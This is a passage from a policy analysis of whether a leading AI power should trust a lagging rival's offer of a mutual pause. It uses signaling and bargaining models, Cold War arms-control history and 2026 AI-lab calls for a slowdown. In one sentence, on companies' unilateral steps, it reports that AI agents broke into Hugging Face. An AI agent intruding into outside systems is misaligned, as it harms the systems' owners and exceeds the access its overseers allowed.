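The freeze example shows how large the shared danger has to be for the leader to gain from a freeze. Suppose racing again brings each side an expected loss of d, a freeze removes it, and the laggard knows exactly where the gap is heading. If the lead is about to double, racing is worth 10 − d to the leader and the freeze is still worth 8, so the leader should accept once d is above 2, even though the offer shows that the leader would have pulled ahead. Once d is above 3, a laggard that is about to draw level also prefers the freeze, which is worth 7 to it, to racing, which is worth 10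 − d. Both kinds of laggard then make the offer, so the leader learns nothing from it about the gap. Similarly, bidding in the company exercise is profitable if the company is worth more than twice as much to the buyer as to its owners.

President Carter defended the second SALT treaty in 1979 by appealing to a shared danger. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited*, which criticizes the argument, quotes him as saying that the two countries would compete as far ahead as anyone could imagine but had "a common interest in survival". Countries can compete and still share that interest. The United States told the Soviet Union about the idea of permissive action links because an accidental Soviet detonation would have endangered Americans too.

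The second premise holds for some things the two states want. Only one of them can be first to build superintelligence, and one state's gain in influence over a third country is often the other's loss. If an offer concerns only goals like these, or if d is close to zero, the argument for refusal is sound, and hidden information makes it stronger.

### When relative gains should block a deal

A leader can agree that a deal would benefit it and still object that the laggard would gain more. Political scientists debated this objection in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Many had thought cheating was the main obstacle to cooperation between states, but Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that states also worry about how the gains are divided, because today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy. In his formula, a state values a deal at its own payoff minus k times the amount by which its partner's payoff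 is larger, where k measures how sensitive the state is to the gap.

Under this formula, the leader values the earlier deal, which gave it 5 and the laggard 15, at 5 − 10k, so it signs if k is below 0.5. Suppose the deal also spares each side an expected loss of 20 from a disaster. The gains become 25 and 35. The gap is still 10, but the leader now signs if k is below 2.5. A large shared danger can therefore outweigh quite a strong concern with relative gains.

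Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that relative gains matter much less when there are many states. A state that gets 5 from a deal while its partner gets 15 falls 10 behind the partner, but it moves 5 ahead of everyone outside the deal. This gives the United States little reason to worry less about relative gains, since China is its only close rival in frontier AI. The argument is more relevant to a middle power deciding whether to work with either of them.

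Robert Powell, also writing in 1991, argued that a state can care about relative gains without valuing them for their own sake. It may want only to be safe and rich, but worry that its partner will use a larger gain to attack it later. If war would be too damaging to be worth fighting, the worry disappears and the two can cooperate. On this view, k varies from one deal to the next rather than being a fixed trait of a government.

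Suppose the laggard's extra gain raises the chance that it will later attack or coerce the leader, which would be a loss of 100 to the leader. If the chance rises by 3 percentage points, the expected loss is 3, so the leader should still accept a deal that brings it 5, but it should refuse if the chance rises by 8 points. Help with AI safety tests would probably raise the chance very little. An equal cap that let the laggard catch up just before superintelligence could raise it a lot, particularly if Anthropic is right that AI may shift the balance of power among nations.

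Powell's approach seems the most useful for a leader because it has the leader judge what the rival could do with its gains instead of disliking those gains in general. If the expected harm exceeds the leader's own gain, the leader has good reason to reject the terms on offer, though it may still be able to get better ones.

*Negotiating Primacy* (2025) describes how American negotiators in the Cold War tried to use arms control to limit the Soviet Union's advantages, such as its numbers of weapons, while leaving American strengths in high technology unconstrained. The Reagan and Bush administrations talked about strategic stability, but they adapted the idea to support a nuclear balance that favored the United States. The Soviet Union still signed the START treaty in 1991, so concern about relative gains affected what the treaty limited but did not prevent an agreement.

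### The same proposal from Reagan and from Gorbachev

People also rate a proposal lower just because an opponent made it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. In the 1980s, Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and their colleagues asked American pedestrians about a plan for drastic cuts in both superpowers' nuclear arms. When the researchers credited the plan to President Reagan, 90 percent of respondents thought it was even-handed or favored the United States. The figure was 80 percent when they credited it to unnamed policy analysts and 44 percent when they credited it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Compared with the analysts' figure, Reagan's name added 10 points and Gorbachev's subtracted 36, so most of the effect came from distrust of the rival rather than loyalty to the president.

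The 36-point drop could reflect rational judgment. A pedestrian cannot easily work out which side would lose more from an arms cut, and might reasonably assume that Gorbachev had calculated this. The buyer in the company exercise should make the same inference. It becomes a bias when the source of a proposal adds nothing to what its terms already show, or when people give the source too much weight.

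Other experiments suggest that people do give it too much weight. Malhotra and Ginges cite studies in which negotiators devalued the other side's offers even when the terms had little or no ambiguity, and even when they did not see the other side as an opponent. They also cite Ross's *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (1995) for the finding that people think less of a proposal after the other side has offered it.

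*Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) reports the same effect in a live conflict. Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli-written peace plan lower when told it came from the Palestinians than when told it came from the Israeli government. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both marked down a Palestinian plan when they thought it came from the other side. Jewish "hawks", but not "doves", also thought a proposal was worse for their own people when told it came from a dovish Israeli government, so a government can set off the same reaction in its own citizens.

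A rival's support for a deal does not always have this effect. In 2006, Malhotra and Ginges had interviewers telephone 450 Israelis about the Geneva Accords, an unofficial plan for a two-state solution. The interviewers asked each participant to imagine poll results showing what other Israelis and Palestinians thought of the plan. The table shows the percentage who would then vote for it.

| | Most Palestinians support it | No information on Palestinians | Most Palestinians oppose it |
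| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Most Israelis support it** | 59 | 58 | 54 |
| **No information on Israelis** | 49 | 55 | 49 |
| **Most Israelis oppose it** | 36 | 30 | 52 |

Palestinian support made no significant difference overall. 48 percent of participants would vote for the plan if most Palestinians supported it, and 52 percent if most opposed it. Agreement between the two peoples seemed to matter more. Support averaged 55 percent when the imagined polls matched and 46 percent when they did not, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Participants thought that a balanced deal was more likely to be carried out.

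Each cell has only about 50 people, so the gap between 36 and 52 percent in the bottom row could easily be chance. The participants also learned who liked the plan rather than who wrote it, which may explain why the results look so different from those of Maoz and colleagues. But their reasoning usefully corrects Spence's. A leader should want the laggard to benefit from a deal, because a laggard that gets nothing from it has little reason to keep it.

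The company exercise and the Reagan study show people making opposite mistakes. The bidders ignored what a seller's acceptance implied about the company, while many pedestrians probably read too much into Gorbachev's name. A leader's officials therefore shouldn't adjust all their judgments toward trust, or all toward suspicion. They should be more suspicious where the value of a deal depends on facts that only the laggard knows, such as how many chips it has hidden. Where the terms are plain, they could ask what they would think of the same text if an ally had sent it.

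### How Dulles read Soviet conciliation

John Foster Dulles, US secretary of state from 1953 to 1959, is the classic case of an official in a leading power whom no friendly gesture could reassure. In *The belief system and national images*, Holsti (1962) studied how Dulles's beliefs affected his view of the Soviet Union. Holsti started from the idea that decision-makers act on their image of a situation, which may be inaccurate. He coded Dulles's public statements for how hostile, strong and successful Dulles thought the Soviet Union was, and whether he thought it good or bad.

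When Dulles thought Soviet policy had become less hostile, he tended to attribute this to weakness or failure, and his general opinion of the Soviet Union hardly changed. Since he also took hostile acts as confirmation that it was bad, neither kind of behavior could count against his view. Political scientists later called this an "inherent bad faith" model of an opponent.

The same reasoning is very tempting for a leader in AI, because a trailing rival really is weaker. Weakness can always explain the rival's offer, whether or not the rival is also afraid of AI. An official who accepts that explanation every time will also tend to recommend more pressure, since pressure seems to have produced the offer.

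Dulles was not necessarily being unreasonable. The political scientist Robert Jervis warned against assuming that it is irrational to fit new information to existing beliefs. Someone with good evidence that a rival is hostile should not drop the belief after one kind gesture, but the belief becomes a problem if no evidence could change it. Even Dulles altered his perceptions of the Soviet Union in 1956, as did President Eisenhower, according to Ullrich's *American Perceptions of Destalinisation*, a thesis on how Americans saw the changes that followed Stalin's death in 1953. By then, they might have been misreading a real change for about three years.

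### Leaders are accused of bad motives too

People who distrust a laggard's offer assume the laggard wants time to catch up. When a leader calls for a slowdown, people assume it wants to freeze its advantage, as they did when American AI companies asked for a slower pace in 2026.

On June 4, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On September 12 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He argued that work on preventing risks needed time to keep up, and noted that people had accused Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture (shaping rules to suit itself) when it had previously called for regulation. Within nine hours the four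 biggest AI labs had all endorsed a slower pace, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

American AI companies' calls for a safety slowdown quickly drew accusations of self-interest. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down and stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). Chinese state media agreed with the American critics about the motive, which Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) described as "maintaining market dominance".

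A slower race would benefit the companies by letting them spend less on training while still earning from their existing products. Safety rules written around large companies could also keep smaller ones out. Both points come from 정 (2026), *'개발 속도 조절' 주장하지만 속셈은 복잡한 美 AI기업들*, an article on the companies' mixed motives from the Korean site iNews24.

Self-interest of this kind fits only some of the positions that companies' leaders have taken on a coordinated AI slowdown. It would lead the company in front to support a slowdown and the companies behind it to oppose one. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, which is behind, was opposed. So was Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which would presumably sell fewer chips. But Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported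 Amodei, although a freeze would leave them behind Anthropic.

A critic can answer that a freeze would protect all four companies as a group, because they are all ahead of the start-ups and the Chinese labs. That may well be true, but a theory that can be adjusted to fit any list of supporters has the same weakness as Dulles's image of the Soviet Union.

Sacks's demand that the companies act first, without conditions, does not fairly test their sincerity. Stopping alone is the worst outcome for a company in the prisoner's dilemma, so even a truly frightened company would ask the others to stop too. The employees who signed the July petition made this point, citing "intense competitive pressure". Likewise, a trailing state could be truly frightened and still make its own restraint depend on the leader's.

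Companies can still take smaller steps alone. Altman said that OpenAI paused its own model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to giving outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes a section on what Anthropic has done voluntarily. The pause is better evidence of willingness to slow down than the access is, because giving evaluators access does not by itself delay the next model.

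A trailing rival's weakness can also be a reason to hope it will cooperate. In Astral Codex Ten's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the supporter of a pause argues that China has more incentive than America to stop because it is losing the race. The opponent treats every proposal for a mutual pause as a plan for America to stop alone. A critic of talks on a mutual pause could also cite China's position as proof that its interest in them was selfish, and both the supporter and this critic could be right.

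Karpf's main objection would apply even if Amodei were completely sincere, because it concerns whether the AI industry should police itself. A leading state can likewise believe that a laggard is honestly afraid of AI and still object to the limits and inspectors the laggard proposes.

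## What an offer reveals about the laggard's intentions

A laggard's statement that it fears AI is cheap talk, because the laggard can say it just as easily whether or not it is sincere. A costly signal is an act that a sincere party is willing to take and an insincere one would rather avoid. A laggard is sincere here if it has the preferences of the trust game, meaning it will keep to a halt as long as the leader does. An insincere laggard has the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma and would rather keep racing while the leader halts.

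Suppose the leader gives a 30 percent chance that its rival is sincere, and thinks that sincere and insincere laggards would both propose a halt 90 percent of the time. Out of 100 possible rivals, 27 sincere ones and 63 insincere ones would make the offer. The leader learns nothing about the rival's sincerity from the offer, since 27 out of 90 is still 30 percent. Now suppose the offer includes intrusive inspection, which 60 percent of sincere laggards would accept but only 10 percent of insincere ones. That leaves 18 sincere rivals out of 25, and the leader's estimate rises to 72 percent.

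The leader's estimate that the laggard is sincere rises when the laggard accepts inspection, because sincere laggards are six times as likely as insincere ones to accept. A step taken by only 6 percent of sincere laggards and 1 percent of insincere ones would be just as convincing, but the leader would rarely see it. If the laggard refuses inspection, the estimate falls to 16 percent rather than zero, because some sincere laggards have military secrets to protect.

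A signal can be credible if it would hurt only a dishonest sender. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) uses the standard distinction between tying hands and sinking costs. A government ties its hands when it arranges to suffer if it breaks its word, for example by making a public promise that voters or allies will punish it for breaking. If it keeps its word, it loses nothing. A government sinks costs when it takes a loss immediately, whatever it does later, as it would by dismantling a data center.

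Most of the signals a laggard can use to reassure the leader involve sunk costs. Voters tend to punish leaders more for backing down from a threat than for abandoning a concession to a rival, so a promise of restraint does little to bind a government. Cutting its own forces also makes a state more vulnerable to third parties. Some sincere states will therefore hold back, which makes it easier for insincere ones to pass as sincere with a small gesture.

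### Kydd's model of reassurance

The political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out how large a gesture has to be to reassure another state. His *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) finds that sincere states can reassure each other if they are more willing than insincere ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out a version of Kydd's model with the payoffs below.

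| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Sincere state cooperates** | 2 | −1 |
| **Sincere state defects** | 1 | 0 |
| **Insincere state cooperates** | 1 | −1 |
| **Insincere state defects** | 2 | 0 |

Each state knows its own type but assigns a probability t to the other being sincere. The states first play a preliminary round in which every payoff is multiplied by a number α, which measures how much is at stake. Each state then revises its estimate based on what the other did, and they play the main round at full stakes.

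In the main round, an insincere state always defects. If t is the probability that the other state is sincere, a sincere state expects a payoff of 2t − (1 − t) from cooperating and t from defecting, so it cooperates only if t is at least one half. If t is 30 percent and there is no preliminary round, two sincere states will both defect and get nothing, although each would have kept a deal.

The preliminary round can save them if sincere states cooperate in it and insincere ones don't. An insincere state could pretend, which would cost it α whatever its partner did, because it would get 1 instead of 2 or −1 instead of 0. In return it could exploit a sincere partner in the main round, a gain of 2 with probability t. It will not bother to pretend if α is above 2t. A sincere state that cooperates in the preliminary round gains α if its partner is sincere and loses α if not, an expected loss of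 α(1 − 2t) when t is below one half. It also gains 2t, on average, from cooperation in the main round. The two types therefore separate if

2t < α < 2t/(1 − 2t)

When trust (t) is 30 percent, the preliminary deal must be worth between 0.6 and 1.5 times as much as the main one (α). An exchange of incident alerts would be worth too little to show much about whether the rival would keep to a halt in training. When t is 10 percent, the range is 0.2 to 0.25, so a smaller first step is enough but there is much less room for error. If the step is too small, some insincere states will take it in order to cheat later, and if it is too large, even sincere states will refuse.

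There is always some workable range, however low t is, and Kydd concluded that sincere states can always find a way to reassure each other. Yoder and Haynes tested this on 321 people, almost all undergraduates, who played the game for small sums. They secretly assigned each player a type, told both players the odds that a partner was sincere, and varied α from 0.2 to 2.

The mechanism worked in the direction Kydd predicted. Sincere players made less than 60 percent of the cooperative first moves when α was 0.2, but nearly 85 percent when it was 2. Pairs of sincere players cooperated most often in the main round when the preliminary stakes were moderate. But these pairs cooperated much less often than the model predicts. When players knew that only a third of partners were sincere, sincere pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at moderate stakes. Low trust was therefore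 a bigger obstacle than Kydd thought, and the experiment was a favorable test, since the players knew the exact odds and payoffs, which governments do not.

### Why weakness blurs the signal

In Kydd's game the two states are equally strong and stay that way, whereas a laggard is weaker but may soon catch up. Yoder argues that a weak state that expects to rise has good reason to cooperate whatever its goals are. The stronger state will act to hold it back if it shows hostile intentions early, so it does better to cooperate, grow in peace and press its demands later. Its good behavior under pressure is therefore a poor guide to what it will do when the pressure is gone.

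In the inspection example, suppose sanctions and chip controls are hurting the laggard so much that 40 percent of insincere laggards, rather than 10 percent, would accept inspectors to get relief. The leader should raise its estimate that the laggard is sincere only from 30 to 39 percent. The leader's own pressure has made the same offer less informative.

Yoder thinks this is why American observers found China's intentions hard to judge in the early 2000s. China was cooperating with most US-led institutions, but a China with hostile aims would have done so too, because cooperation helped it avoid containment while its economy grew. Non-cooperation can be just as ambiguous. A weaker state may contribute little to a shared good, such as open trade, because the stronger one already provides it. Similarly, a laggard that does little safety research may be hostile to safety or may be relying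 on the leader's published research.

The issue on which a state cooperates also matters, because a laggard could concede something it cares little about to look agreeable on everything else. For example, its agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons is weak evidence about whether it would stop training stronger models.

This argument applies best to a laggard that is catching up. A laggard that is falling further behind will have fewer opportunities to act on its future intentions, so the leader has less reason to worry about them. However, as the estimates of China's position show, a leader may not know whether its rival is catching up or falling behind.

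### Changing the pressure to see what the rival does

A leader can try to make the laggard's behavior more informative by easing pressure in some area and watching the response. In Yoder (2019), *Retrenchment as a Screening Mechanism*, a declining power withdraws from a region, which tempts a hostile rising power to overturn the order there. If the rising power still cooperates, its cooperation is stronger evidence of good intentions than it was before the withdrawal. Suppose 90 percent of both sincere and insincere rivals behave well under pressure, and that when the leader eases off, the rate stays the same for sincere rivals but falls to 40 percent for insincere ones. Good behavior after the easing would then raise the leader's estimate that the rival is sincere from 30 percent to 49 percent.

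*The Uncertainty of Decline*, Yoder's dissertation on the same idea, includes Britain's withdrawal from the Western Hemisphere around 1900 as one of its cases. The United States had quarreled with Britain over regional issues that mattered far more to Americans than to the British. Once those were settled in America's favor, the two countries' remaining goals turned out to be largely compatible.

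Loosening pressure is riskier in AI if it means selling the laggard more advanced chips, since the leader cannot take back whatever the laggard trains on them. The leader would do better to offer something it can withdraw, such as rented access to chips kept on its own territory. It would also need to watch the laggard long enough that an insincere one would find it hard to keep waiting.

A second method is to keep some pressure on the laggard however it behaves. Yoder (2019), in *Hedging for Better Bets*, finds that limited containment reduces a hostile state's incentive to pretend, because pretending no longer frees it from opposition. In Kydd's game, suppose a hedge halves the value of main-round cooperation to a sincere state and the value of cheating to an insincere one. With t at 30 percent, the two types now separate when α is between 0.3 and 0.75, so a first step half as large is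 enough. But a sincere rival also gains less from cooperating.

A leader might also avoid announcing exactly what would convince it. *Offsetting Uncertainty* (Haynes and Yoder) finds that honest signaling is easier when the sender does not know what the receiver counts as cooperative, because an insincere sender then cannot tailor its behavior to please. But a leader that does announce a test has to be willing to accept the result. In 1953 President Eisenhower named a treaty on Austria among the acts that would show Soviet good faith. The Soviet Union signed one in 1955 and withdrew its troops, but the administration still dismissed it as a maneuver, according to Bowen's 2021 dissertation, *Getting Your Message Across*.

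### Four marks of sincerity

These arguments suggest four things for the leader to look for:

- **Limits on the laggard's own program.** Unlike an equal cap at the leader's level, a halt to the laggard's own most advanced training runs costs it something today.
- **Inspection at home.** Inspectors make cheating harder, which hurts only a laggard that planned to cheat, although they may also see things an honest laggard would prefer to hide.
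- **Unilateral steps.** A laggard that acts first takes the risk that the leader will not follow.
- **An offer that survives an improvement in the laggard's position.** If the laggard repeats the offer after it has caught up somewhat, weakness becomes a less likely explanation.

The Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, is probably the best case for testing what an offer reveals about a laggard's intentions. It matched the United States in nuclear weapons and had more troops in Europe, but its economy was failing and it could not afford both reform and an arms race.

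### The nuclear test moratorium

In the summer of 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration treated the invitation as a propaganda ploy, according to Time, which itself called the Soviet freeze "rather self-serving". On December 5 Gorbachev wrote to Reagan that if the United States joined, American inspectors would be welcome in the Soviet Union to settle questions about cheating. The administration then began to listen, because the Soviet Union had refused such visits for 25 years.

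The United States still did not join. When Gorbachev extended the moratorium in August 1986, a State Department spokesman said a moratorium was not in the security interests of the United States or its allies (Los Angeles Times, *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*). US government analysts writing in FBIS Trends (1986), a digest of foreign media, thought Gorbachev was speaking mainly to Reagan's critics in Western Europe and America. The Soviet Union resumed testing on February 26, 1987.

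The moratorium had two of the four marks, since it was unilateral and limited the Soviet Union's own program. But it was limited as a signal because nobody in Washington could be sure how much the Soviet Union was giving up. A country that has just finished a series of tests can stop for a year without losing much, and it can start again whenever it likes. The same would be true of an AI laggard that announced a pause in training just after finishing its newest model.

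The resumption of testing does not show that Gorbachev was insincere, because in the trust game a sincere state also goes back to racing if its partner never stops. The State Department's answer suggests that the United States would have refused even if it had been certain of his sincerity, because it wanted to keep testing.

### The INF Treaty

In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Under it the Soviet Union destroyed 889 intermediate-range and 957 shorter-range missiles, and the United States destroyed 677 and 169, according to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019). In total, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles, more than twice the American 846.

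The Soviet figure included 239 SS-23s, which were new and highly mobile. Soviet negotiators said the missile could fly only 400 kilometers, which would have put it outside the treaty. Gorbachev gave it up anyway, and his military criticized him heavily for it.

The Soviet sacrifice was smaller than it looks from the raw numbers. The American missiles in Europe could reach Soviet targets within minutes, and the Soviet leadership considered them the most threatening weapons it faced. The Soviet military supported the treaty for that reason, though it objected to including the shorter-range missiles. Even a hostile Soviet government might have thought the exchange worthwhile.

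Soviet willingness to allow inspections was harder to explain away. In March 1987 the United States proposed inspections at "any time and place" and was surprised when the Soviets accepted. In April, Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz a more thorough system than the United States was prepared to accept. Jack Matlock, then US ambassador in Moscow, saw the new Soviet position on verification as a symbol of growing trust. Soviet acceptance evidently contradicted what American officials believed about their rival, so they had good reason to revise their view of it.

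Bowen notes that by the Moscow summit in the spring of 1988, Reagan had taken back his description of the Soviet Union as an evil empire and was giving Gorbachev credit for his reforms. The treaty alone does not explain this change, because Reagan had also met Gorbachev several times and the Soviet Union was leaving Afghanistan. His vice president, George H. W. Bush, had seen the same events up close and remained doubtful.

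Even the concessions behind the treaty had partly tactical motives. In February 1987 Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev recommended a major new arms-control initiative, partly because resumed nuclear testing would damage the Soviet image in Europe. An offer made partly for publicity can still bind the government that makes it.

### The troop cuts of December 1988

On December 7, 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut 500,000 of its roughly 5 million troops over two years, without asking for anything in return. By Bowen's account, the cuts were 20 percent larger than the most Western governments had demanded in talks on conventional forces. The Los Angeles Times' *Political Impact of Soviet Decision Weighed* quoted Arnold Horelick, a Soviet specialist at RAND and UCLA, as saying that the men mattered less to him than the six divisions and 5,000 tanks that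 would go with them. An army needs tanks to invade, so giving them up is stronger evidence of its plans than cutting clerks or construction troops.

American intelligence did not predict Gorbachev's announcement that he would cut 500,000 troops. In an estimate the month before, analysts judged that the Soviet Union would prefer to trade cuts with NATO, and that it might pass off a reorganization as a unilateral reduction. Douglas MacEachin, who ran Soviet analysis at the CIA, was testifying to a Senate committee as Gorbachev spoke. He said that if his office had forecast a cut of 500,000, "we would have been told we were crazy". His testimony appears in Savranskaya and Blanton (2008), *Reagan, Gorbachev and Bush at Governor's Island*, a collection of declassified documents.

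Bowen argues that American officials believed a Soviet signal when they could see a Soviet leader risking his position to send it. Gorbachev took that risk. He presented the cuts to the Politburo without giving the numbers, and his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev warned him to expect opposition from the military. The officers' resentment later contributed to the coup attempt of August 1991.

President-elect Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, accepted that the cuts were a real attempt at reassurance, but they did not conclude that the Soviet Union had changed. This was partly because they thought Gorbachev had taken on so much risk that hardliners might remove him and reverse his policies. When a leader endangers himself to prove his sincerity, his rival can rely less on his staying in power. A leading AI power faces the same difficulty if the laggard's offer depends on one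 politician whose own security services dislike it.

Scowcroft also doubted Gorbachev himself. In January 1989 he said publicly that Gorbachev was mounting a "peace offensive" to make trouble within the Western alliance, and he later described the UN speech as a "largely rhetorical flourish". In a September directive, the president asked for changes in Soviet forces and institutions that Moscow could reverse only at great cost. In October the intelligence agencies confirmed that the Soviet Union was carrying out the cuts and that they would seriously weaken its forces in Eastern Europe, but added that most of what it was doing "makes military sense".

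Bush began to change his assessment only when he met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989, a year after the speech. There he became confident that the Soviet Union would not use force to stop German reunification or the democratic movements in Eastern Europe. Letting those countries go would have been a major sacrifice for a Soviet leader with aggressive aims. But even this evidence was ambiguous, because by then the Soviet Union could hardly have resisted.

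### Does economic need explain it all?

Skeptics argued that Gorbachev acted as he did because he could not afford to do anything else. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* cited an overextended empire, a sputtering economy and a shrinking pool of recruits. Gorbachev's own words support part of this explanation. In November 1988, he told the Politburo that the Soviet Union spent more than twice as much on its military as the United States did.

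The need to save money explains Gorbachev's troop cuts fairly well. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had announced a cut more than twice as large, 1.2 million troops, in January 1960. Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, thought this cut made sense as a way to free resources for the civilian economy while relying more on missiles. The Eisenhower administration accepted that the cut was real, saw no change in Soviet intentions, and went on worrying about the missiles. An AI laggard could likewise give up something expensive, such as a planned data center, while moving its best researchers to a project that the deal doesn't cover.

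Economic need explains other Soviet steps less well. Admitting inspectors saved no money, although a government desperate for better relations might accept them in exchange. It is also hard to explain by need alone why Moscow made the 1988 cuts unilaterally. American analysts knew about the Soviet economy and still expected Moscow to hold out for matching cuts by NATO, which would have saved it just as much money and left it safer.

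In *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, Zubok argues that the threat of nuclear disaster was another important reason for Gorbachev and his colleagues to disarm, and quotes the former foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze saying so. But Shevardnadze was speaking after the event, as were the Soviet leaders who denied, according to Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, that American military strength had intimidated them. They had obvious reasons to remember it that way. Internal documents from the time are better evidence, and Savranskaya and Blanton conclude from them that the change in Soviet thinking was real.

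Being in trouble makes a laggard more likely to offer cooperation whether it plans to comply or to cheat, so the leader learns little about its rival's intentions from finding out that it is in trouble. The leader learns more by asking whether a rival in equal trouble that planned to cheat would have chosen the same terms. Such a rival would quite possibly have chosen the moratorium, but probably not the INF inspections. The inspections also made the question less urgent, because they would have helped the United States catch cheating.

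In an April 1989 intelligence estimate, American analysts disagreed about whether Gorbachev's cooperative policies would last. Some saw them as a search for "breathing space" and feared that Moscow would become combative again once its economy recovered. Others saw a lasting change in how Moscow defined its interests. Only Soviet behavior after a recovery could have settled the disagreement, and the Soviet economy never recovered. An AI laggard's position can improve within weeks, when it releases a model that closes most of the gap, and the leader can then see whether the offer still stands.

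## Whether the laggard will keep the bargain once it catches up

A laggard can sign an agreement sincerely and still break it two years later, when it is stronger and has more to gain from racing. By then the leader may have held back for two years and lost its lead. A costly signal shows what the laggard wants now, but the leader also has to judge what the laggard, perhaps under a different government, will want after it catches up.

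This is the commitment problem, in which a party cannot bind itself to keep a promise once its position improves. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), showed that it can lead to war even between states that understand each other's motives perfectly. In his model, a rising state will demand more once it is stronger, and its rival will then have to give way or fight on worse terms. The rising state might want to promise now that it will ask for less later, but nobody could hold it to that. The declining state may therefore attack early, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, to avoid the peace it would later have to accept.

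Fearon's example is Europe before 1914, when Austrian and German leaders feared Russia's growing power. Russia might have wanted to promise not to press its claims in the Balkans too hard, but Fearon thinks this promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He claims only that the fear of a stronger Russia made Berlin more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself. An AI leader in the same position can refuse the pause and keep racing, which is a milder option than war.

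Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how big a change in power has to be to make a bargain fail. Suppose AI is worth 100 in total to the two states if they avoid a race. If they race today, the leader can expect 60 and the laggard 20, and the race destroys the other 20. Both would be better off with a split of 70 and 30. But if a pause lets the laggard draw level, it could then expect 45 from a race and will insist on at least that much. That leaves the leader with no more than 55, so the leader does better to race now.

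The deal fails because the pause improves the laggard's position by 25, while avoiding the race saves only 20. If the pause improved it by 10, the leader could still hope for up to 70. In Powell's analysis, bargains break down when shifts in power are large and rapid. That is a reason to prefer staged agreements to an equal cap that lets the laggard catch up all at once. A freeze avoids the problem as long as it actually keeps both sides where they are.

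The leader has a commitment problem too. If it is about to build superintelligence, it cannot easily promise credibly to treat the laggard well afterwards, and a laggard that expects to be treated badly has a reason to break a pause it would otherwise favor. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong essay that applies Fearon's argument to AI, argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state builds superintelligence.

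Governments can sometimes enforce a deal themselves by threatening to stop cooperating if the other side cheats. With the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma above, a state that keeps to a mutual halt gets 3 in every round. If it cheats, it gets 4 once and then 2 in every later round, because its rival races too. A state does at least as well by keeping the deal if each round has at least a 50 percent chance of being followed by another. But if one round of cheating wins the race permanently, the cheater gets 4 in every round and the threat is useless. Fearon compares this case to two gunslingers, who cannot learn to cooperate by trial and error because one who wrongly trusts the other is killed.

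Even where threats do work, the long future that makes a deal easier to enforce also gives each side a reason to hold out for better terms, because the terms will last longer (Fearon 1998, *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*).

### Inspections that reveal too much

The laggard's future intentions would matter much less if the leader could see any cheating at once and restart. Coe and Vaynman (2019) prove a strong version of this in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, using a model in which one state can arm in secret and the other can monitor it. If monitoring revealed whether the first state was arming and nothing else, the two could always agree on a limit, however tempting it was to cheat.

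Real inspections also reveal other things, such as how well a base is defended. A deal therefore needs enough inspection to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. Sometimes no amount of inspection meets both conditions. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is the main reason arms control is so rare.

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The worst disputes were over Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office, an agency that both concealed weapons programs and protected Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, so he had a reason besides hiding weapons to keep inspectors out. Senior American officials took his obstruction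 as evidence that he still had weapons programs.

The officials were wrong about the weapons but right not to trust Iraq in the long run, because it planned to restart its programs once sanctions ended. The leader in an AI pause could mistakenly treat a refusal to admit inspectors as proof of cheating, or two years of compliance as proof that the laggard will go on complying.

AI inspections would have the same drawback. An inspector who can confirm that a data center is not training a forbidden model may also learn how the lab trains its permitted ones, or which military systems run there. The leader has more to lose from exposing its training methods because they are better. The laggard may fear that a full list of its data centers would help the leader sabotage them.

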